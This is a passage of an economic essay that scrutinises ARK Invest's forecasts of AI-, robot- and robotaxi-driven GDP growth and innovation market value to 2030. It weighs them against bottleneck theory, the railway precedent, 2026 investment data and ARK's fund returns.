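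Half of the total comes from the assumption that owners spend half their freed time doing paid work. At $37 an hour, roughly the average American wage, $31,000 is 16 hours of extra work a week in every home with a robot. Across 72 million homes, that equals about 29 million full-time jobs. Many homeowners are retired, and many others already work as much as they want to. Employers would also have to create these jobs while robots and AI agents were taking over existing ones. Winton says that people freed from driving will "likely" watch Netflix, and there is little reason to expect people freed from housework to behave so differently. If none of the freed time becomes paid work, the boost to US growth falls from nearly 3 points to about 1.4.

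ARK's price of $20,000 a year for five years, or $100,000 per robot, is also questionable. ARK bases it on what owners would pay for the time they save, but it also uses Wright's law, which implies that robots will get cheap as production grows. If competition brings the price down to $25,000, each robot's purchase adds $5,000 a year to GDP instead of $20,000. Owners would be better off, but GDP would include less of the benefit. If there were also no extra paid work, the boost would fall to about 0.7 points.

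Putting robots in 72 million homes in five years means selling an average of more than 14 million a year, close to the 15 million cars Americans buy each year. Winton dates the investment in humanoids to the 2030s, and a slide in the same edition suggests that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, could reach human-level performance around 2030. So even if every assumption holds, household robots would mostly raise growth after the period the 7.3% forecast covers. And since the US economy is about a quarter of the world's, 3 extra percentage points of American growth would add only about 0.8 points to world growth.

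### Robotaxis, and the platforms that GDP hardly needs

Robotaxis could arrive sooner, and ARK's estimate for them is worldwide. In *Autonomous Taxis May Have The Most Impact On GDP Of Any Innovation*, Keeney (2023) expected them to add a net $26 trillion to yearly world GDP by 2030, or 2 to 3 percentage points of growth a year. She counts $9 trillion from fares, $17 trillion from passengers' freed time, $3 trillion from people who would otherwise miss work because of accidents, and $1 trillion from sales of driverless cars to fleets. She then subtracts $4 trillion for lower spending on private cars, fuel, and the repairs and hospital care that follow accidents.

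Subtracting these losses makes the estimate more careful than many forecasts of this kind, but most of the gain again depends on what people do with the time they no longer spend driving. Winton values unpaid driving in the United States at $4 trillion. If other countries drove as much relative to their income, the worldwide figure would be roughly four times that, or $16 trillion. Keeney's $17 trillion therefore requires passengers to turn nearly all their former driving time into measured output. She counts streaming a film as productive, but an hour of streaming adds far less to GDP than an hour's wage. Without the freed time, the net gain is $9 trillion.

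These two technologies have accounted for most of the growth ARK forecasts. Fortune (2023) quotes ARK's claim that robotics and energy storage, a category in which ARK includes robotaxis, could by themselves raise real GDP by 30% by 2030. Over eight years that is about 3.3 points a year. In 2024 ARK Invest wrote that adaptive robots and robotaxis alone could produce almost all of the expected acceleration. It thought AI software, blockchains and multiomics could also transform the economy, but that official statistics might miss their effects. So its 2024 estimate for AI included consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, which GDP leaves out.

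Blockchains and multiomics could therefore fall short of ARK's expectations without much effect on the 7% forecast. AI is essential because both robots and driverless cars run on it, which fits ARK's view of AI as the catalyst. But the forecast is much less diversified than a list of five platforms suggests. If robotaxis and robots arrive five years late, most of the acceleration ARK described in 2024 will be late too. By 2026 ARK was giving more weight to data centers and AI agents. Winton writes that every platform should provide a structural boost but doesn't say how large each boost is.

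### Bottlenecks

Economists who estimate the effect of AI alone usually get much smaller numbers. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would profitably take over about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 14% on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade. In 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI would raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI would raise world GDP by 7% over ten years. Under ARK's forecast, world GDP after five years would be 22% larger than it would be at the IMF's growth rate.

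The comparison is slightly unfair to ARK, because its forecast also includes robots, vehicles and a construction boom. AI has also improved a great deal since Acemoglu chose his inputs, and his figure of 4.6% of tasks now looks low. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that he deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead and distrusts longer forecasts of what AI might do for research. But ARK's deadline falls within those ten years, and multiplying his estimate by ten would still give only 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points a year.

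The main theoretical reason for low estimates is bottlenecks. Suppose that producing anything requires a fixed amount of every task, that AI makes a share s of the work A times as productive, and that workers can move freely between tasks. Output then rises to

Y = 1 / (s/A + 1 − s)

times its old level. If AI improves half the work, output can never more than double, however good the AI becomes, because people still have to do the other half. Jones finds this pattern in farming. In 2018 one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. Food became cheap, and the economy now consists mostly of things that are harder to improve. Jones also uses driverless cars as an example. They replace the driver but don't get anyone across town faster, and more of them may mean more traffic.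 ARK can answer that the gain is the passenger's time, but this brings back the question of whether passengers will work.

Bottlenecks are a stronger objection to explosive growth than to five years at 7%. By the formula above, AI and robots could produce ARK's extra 22% by making half of all work nearly 60% more productive. If they reached only a fifth of the work, they would have to make it about ten times as productive. ARK's forecast for 2030 therefore depends mostly on the technologies reaching a large share of the world's work very quickly.

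Recent theoretical papers reach different conclusions about long-run growth. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Jones and Tonetti (2026) model AI that automates both production and research, and find that tasks which improve slowly still hold growth back when other tasks can't easily replace them. Davidson and colleagues (2026) reply with a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In that case, the formula shouldn't treat the share s as fixed, because AI keeps raising it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a related condition for progress in AI itself: doubling cumulative research effort must at least double the effective computing power available to automated researchers. Otherwise each round of progress makes possible less research than the next round requires, and growth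 slows.

Economists also disagree about which bottleneck will last longest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that it will be verification, because people will still have to check the results even if AI does 99% of the work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points to physical tasks, which may remain costly or impossible to automate after AI has mastered reasoning. This second view gives ARK its best theoretical case for convergence. If physical work holds growth back, AI combined with capable robots could achieve much more than AI alone.

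Davidson's reply to Jones describes a faster route to growth. AI that matches the best experts could supply almost unlimited medical, legal and business advice without new infrastructure, and could guide plumbers or factory workers in real time. This doesn't require humanoid robots in the home, so it could spread before 2030. But much of the advice would be nearly free, and ARK itself warned in 2024 that statistics could fail to capture the benefits of AI software.

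## ARK's market-value forecasts and the record to December 2026

ARK's growth forecast matters to its clients because ARK expects share prices to rise with the economy. As Winton puts it, "markets will follow the macros". To track this, ARK estimates innovation market value, the value of listed companies, private companies and cryptoassets (excluding stablecoins) attributable to its five platforms. For years before 2015, ARK uses the technology sector's share of the world market instead, so its long-run chart joins two different measures.

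In 2019 Winton described how ARK values a single technology. Its analysts model how fast costs will fall, how much more people will buy at the lower price, how large the market could get and how quickly people will adopt the product. From these they estimate sales, then cash flows, then a market value.

In 2026 Winton and his colleagues forecast that robotaxis could create about $34 trillion of business value by 2030, with technology platforms taking most of it. That is nearly twice what ARK thought all five platforms in its thesis were worth at the end of 2023. Market value depends on profit margins as well as sales. If the price of a taxi ride halves and people take three times as many rides, sales rise by 50%. If operators keep 20% of sales as profit and investors value them at 20 times yearly profit, each extra dollar of sales adds $4 of market value. With a 5% margin, it adds only $1.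 Wright's law helps forecast costs, but the margin depends on competition.

### Five forecasts

| Published | Starting value | Forecast | Growth a year | Growth a year, all other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Under $6 trillion | Over $50 trillion within 10–15 years | 15–24% | – |
| 2023 | $13 trillion | $200 trillion by 2030 | 40% | – |
| 2024 | $19 trillion | $220 trillion by 2030 | 42% | 3% |
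| 2025 | $28 trillion | $200 trillion by 2030 | 38% | – |
| 2026 | About 21% of the world market | Over 60% of the world market by 2030 | 35% | −4% |

The growth rates for 2019 and the starting share for 2026 are calculated from ARK's other figures. In ARK Invest's *Innovative Insights from Big Ideas 2025* (2025), Wood expects "truly disruptive innovation" to grow from $12 trillion to $140 trillion, and six American technology giants from $16 trillion to $60 trillion. The table adds the two groups together for 2025 because only their combined totals fit that year's growth rate of 38%.

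The 2019 forecast is on track. By ARK's count, innovation market value grew 20% a year from 2020 to 2025, within the range required to meet the forecast. At that pace it would pass $50 trillion around 2031. The 2023 forecast also started well if ARK's categories stayed the same, with market value growing from $13 trillion to $28 trillion in two years, or 47% a year. But some of that growth was a recovery from the 2022 crash in technology shares.

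The 2026 forecast requires growth to accelerate sharply. Innovation market value would multiply by 2.5 in five years at 20% annual growth, and by 4.5 at 35%. ARK's chart, which goes back to 2000, shows no five-year period with annual growth above 20%.

For innovation to reach 60% of the world market by 2030 at ARK's growth rates, it has to start at about 21% at the end of 2025. If the whole market is 100 at that point, innovation grows from 21 to 96 while everything else shrinks from 79 to 64. The whole market then grows by just under 10% a year, barely faster than the 9% ARK expects for nominal GDP. In 2024, ARK had expected the whole market to grow 17% a year, from $117 trillion to $360 trillion. The newer forecast therefore includes much less new wealth and relies more on investors moving their money out of older companies.

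I find the forecast for those older companies the hardest to believe. In 2024 ARK expected their market value to rise from $98 trillion to $140 trillion, and called this 3% a year (it is actually 5%). Two years later it expected them to lose 4% a year. On ARK's own chart, they grew by at least 4.3% a year in every five-year period. If they shrink by 4% a year while nominal GDP grows 9% a year, their value relative to the world economy will fall by almost half.

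Some established companies could well shrink, such as carmakers that can't build a driverless car. But supermarkets, builders and hospitals would buy cheap robots and AI, and some would keep part of the savings. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, tracks 18 fast-growing industries, including AI, cloud services, space and robotics. Their market value has grown 29% a year since 2022, four times as fast as that of other industries. This supports ARK's view that investors are favouring a fairly small group of technologies, but the market value of the other industries still grew by about 7% a year.

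### The railway precedent

Winton admits that a 60% share may sound "outrageous", but points out that railways made up more than 60% of the American stock market in 1870. He argues that they attracted a huge wave of investment, earned high returns on it, turned unpaid travel on foot or horseback into paid travel, and saved people time. He expects the same four channels to raise growth now.

The railway precedent shows that one technology can dominate a stock market. But in 1870 most American farms, shops and factories had no listed shares, while railways had to raise money from the public because track was so expensive. That made it much easier for railways to reach 60% of the market than it would be for a technology today.

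A large share of the market also doesn't mean shareholders did well. If a company worth $100 billion sells $50 billion of new shares, its value rises to about $150 billion, but the old shareholders are no richer. In 2024 ARK described its forecast of more than 40% a year as an "annualized equity return", although it had calculated the growth of total market value, which includes any money AI companies raise by selling new shares.

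Users can gain a lot from a technology whose investors lose money. A farmer could ship grain cheaply whether or not the railway made a profit. Where two lines served the same towns, each had a reason to cut prices to fill its trains, since the track cost the same whether the trains were full or empty. After the panic of 1893, companies with about a quarter of American track went bankrupt, but most of the trains kept running. Wright's law adds to the risk for early investors. If the cost of a robot or an AI chip halves, a latecomer can buy the same capacity for half the money and undercut them.

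Wood has a reasonable reply to comparisons with the dot-com bubble. In *Cathie Wood*, an interview that the investment research firm Morningstar published in early 2026, she points out that the fiber-optic cable of the 1990s lay unused for years, while "every GPU in the world is being utilized" today (GPUs are the chips that run AI). This difference makes a collapse in demand less likely, but the chips could all be in use even if customers weren't paying enough to cover the cost of the chips.

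### Growth and investment so far

World growth hasn't accelerated yet, and the IMF still expects roughly 3% a year. If ARK's 7.3% is an average for 2026 to 2030 and growth is near 3% in 2026, it has to average 8.4% over the other four years. If growth is also 3% in 2027, it has to average 10.3% over the last three.

The United States is doing better. Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports the government's revised estimate of November 25, which put growth in the third quarter at an annual rate of 4.3%. The upward revision came from consumer spending and from business investment, which the AI build-out is fueling. This fits ARK's first channel, higher investment. In early 2025 Wood said that productivity would "grow dramatically", but productivity data don't show the other channels so far. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor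 Statistics, 2026) reports that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

ARK's forecasts have been most clearly successful on investment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. Their plans for 2026 total as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Wood puts world GDP at about $130 trillion, so their spending would rise from 0.3% of GDP to almost 0.6% in one year. That is still far below the 12% she expects all the new technologies to absorb.

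The boom has also pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Winton's argument that the money had been sitting idle on balance sheets weakens the longer this continues.

### The platforms in 2026

Robotaxis are ARK's most important miss. Around 2014, about ten companies, most of them carmakers, promised driverless cars within five or six years, and ARK believed them. According to Wood, only Alphabet's Waymo had a commercial service in the United States at the start of 2025. She then predicted that Tesla would launch one that year and expand it across the country "pretty quickly". Tesla launched one that year, but in early 2026 she was still waiting for the expansion and repeated Elon Musk's goal of covering 25% to 50%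 of major American cities by the end of the year. She told Morningstar that ARK had been "too aggressive" on robotaxis.

Waymo's growing robotaxi service was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo's own analysis found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide.

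Wood expects autonomous transport to generate $10 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. At $20 a ride, Waymo's half a million weekly rides bring in about $0.5 billion a year, so her forecast is roughly 20,000 times as much. Revenue would have to double every eight or nine months to reach $10 trillion in ten years. Her total also includes other companies' robotaxis, driverless trucks and deliveries, but counting them doesn't change the scale of the gap.

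Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. Wood thinks they are developing faster than ARK expected because engineers are reusing what they learned from driverless cars. ARK Invest reported in 2026 that Tesla has announced it is ending Model S and Model X production at its Fremont factory and converting the line to build its Optimus humanoid. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Both are good signs, but ARK's $26 trillion market estimate assumes that robots will do a large part of the world's factory work and housework.

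In energy storage, ARK says solar and battery costs are still falling, but further declines depend on production, and ARK's production forecasts are ambitious. According to Morningstar's *8 big claims in Cathie Wood's ARK Invest outlook*, ARK forecast in 2024 that electric vehicle sales would grow 33% a year, from about 10 million in 2023 to 74 million in 2030. At that rate, sales would reach about 23.5 million in 2026 and more than triple over the next four years.

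Multiomics has made medical progress. Gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease and beta thalassemia, two inherited blood disorders, were already earning revenue at the start of 2025, and ARK reports that the cost of generating biological data is still falling steeply. But Wood calls ARK's genomics fund its "most challenged". She expects AI to cut the cost of developing a drug from $2.4 billion to $600 million or $700 million over the next five years, and the time from 13 years to eight or less. The time forecast will be hard to check within those five years, since a drug started in 2026 and finished in eight years would arrive in 2034.

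Public blockchains show a similar split between use and price. Stablecoin transactions totaled about $15 trillion in 2024, more than Visa's or Mastercard's, though the card networks handled many more payments. By early 2026, bitcoin had fallen about 45% from its October 2025 peak. Wood thinks stablecoins have taken over part of the role she expected bitcoin to play as a refuge for people in countries with weak currencies. She says that alone would cut ARK's most optimistic 2030 bitcoin price of $1.5 million by $200,000 to $300,000. She has nevertheless become more confident in bitcoin because traditional financial institutions are adopting it. On the price, she notes that gold has soared and that it led bitcoin in at least the last two cycles, though two cycles are limited evidence.

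### What the funds' returns can tell us

The ARK Innovation ETF, the firm's best-known fund, gained about 153% in 2020, then lost about 23% in 2021 and 67% in 2022. Over the five years from 2020 to 2024, it returned roughly 16% in total, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies roughly doubled, including dividends. Morningstar described ARK's funds in 2024 as "some of the poorest-performing funds in the past decade".

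ARK's usual response is that investors shouldn't copy an index. In the 2019 paper, Winton called indices "backward looking" because they are full of companies that new technology threatens. Wood also argues that doubt is healthy, since the most durable rising markets climb a "wall of worry". But she can interpret almost any price as support for her view. In the Morningstar interview, she took strong space and defense shares as a sign that the market is beginning to understand the opportunity, and a fall in AI shares as a chance to "buy the dip".

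The funds' losses, like the 153% gain of 2020, are weak evidence about whether the technological thesis is right. Someone who bought at the peak in early 2021 could lose most of their money even if every technology improved on schedule, because the price already reflected expectations of even faster progress. A fund can also hold too little of the companies that benefit. Wood said in early 2025 that the six technology giants had been "getting all the glory" while many other innovative companies toiled away. The genomics fund did badly in years when gene editing began to cure people.

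The returns are more useful for judging how well ARK turns its view of technology into company valuations. The forecasts of $200 trillion depend on that ability, and so far investors who relied on it would mostly have done better with an index fund.
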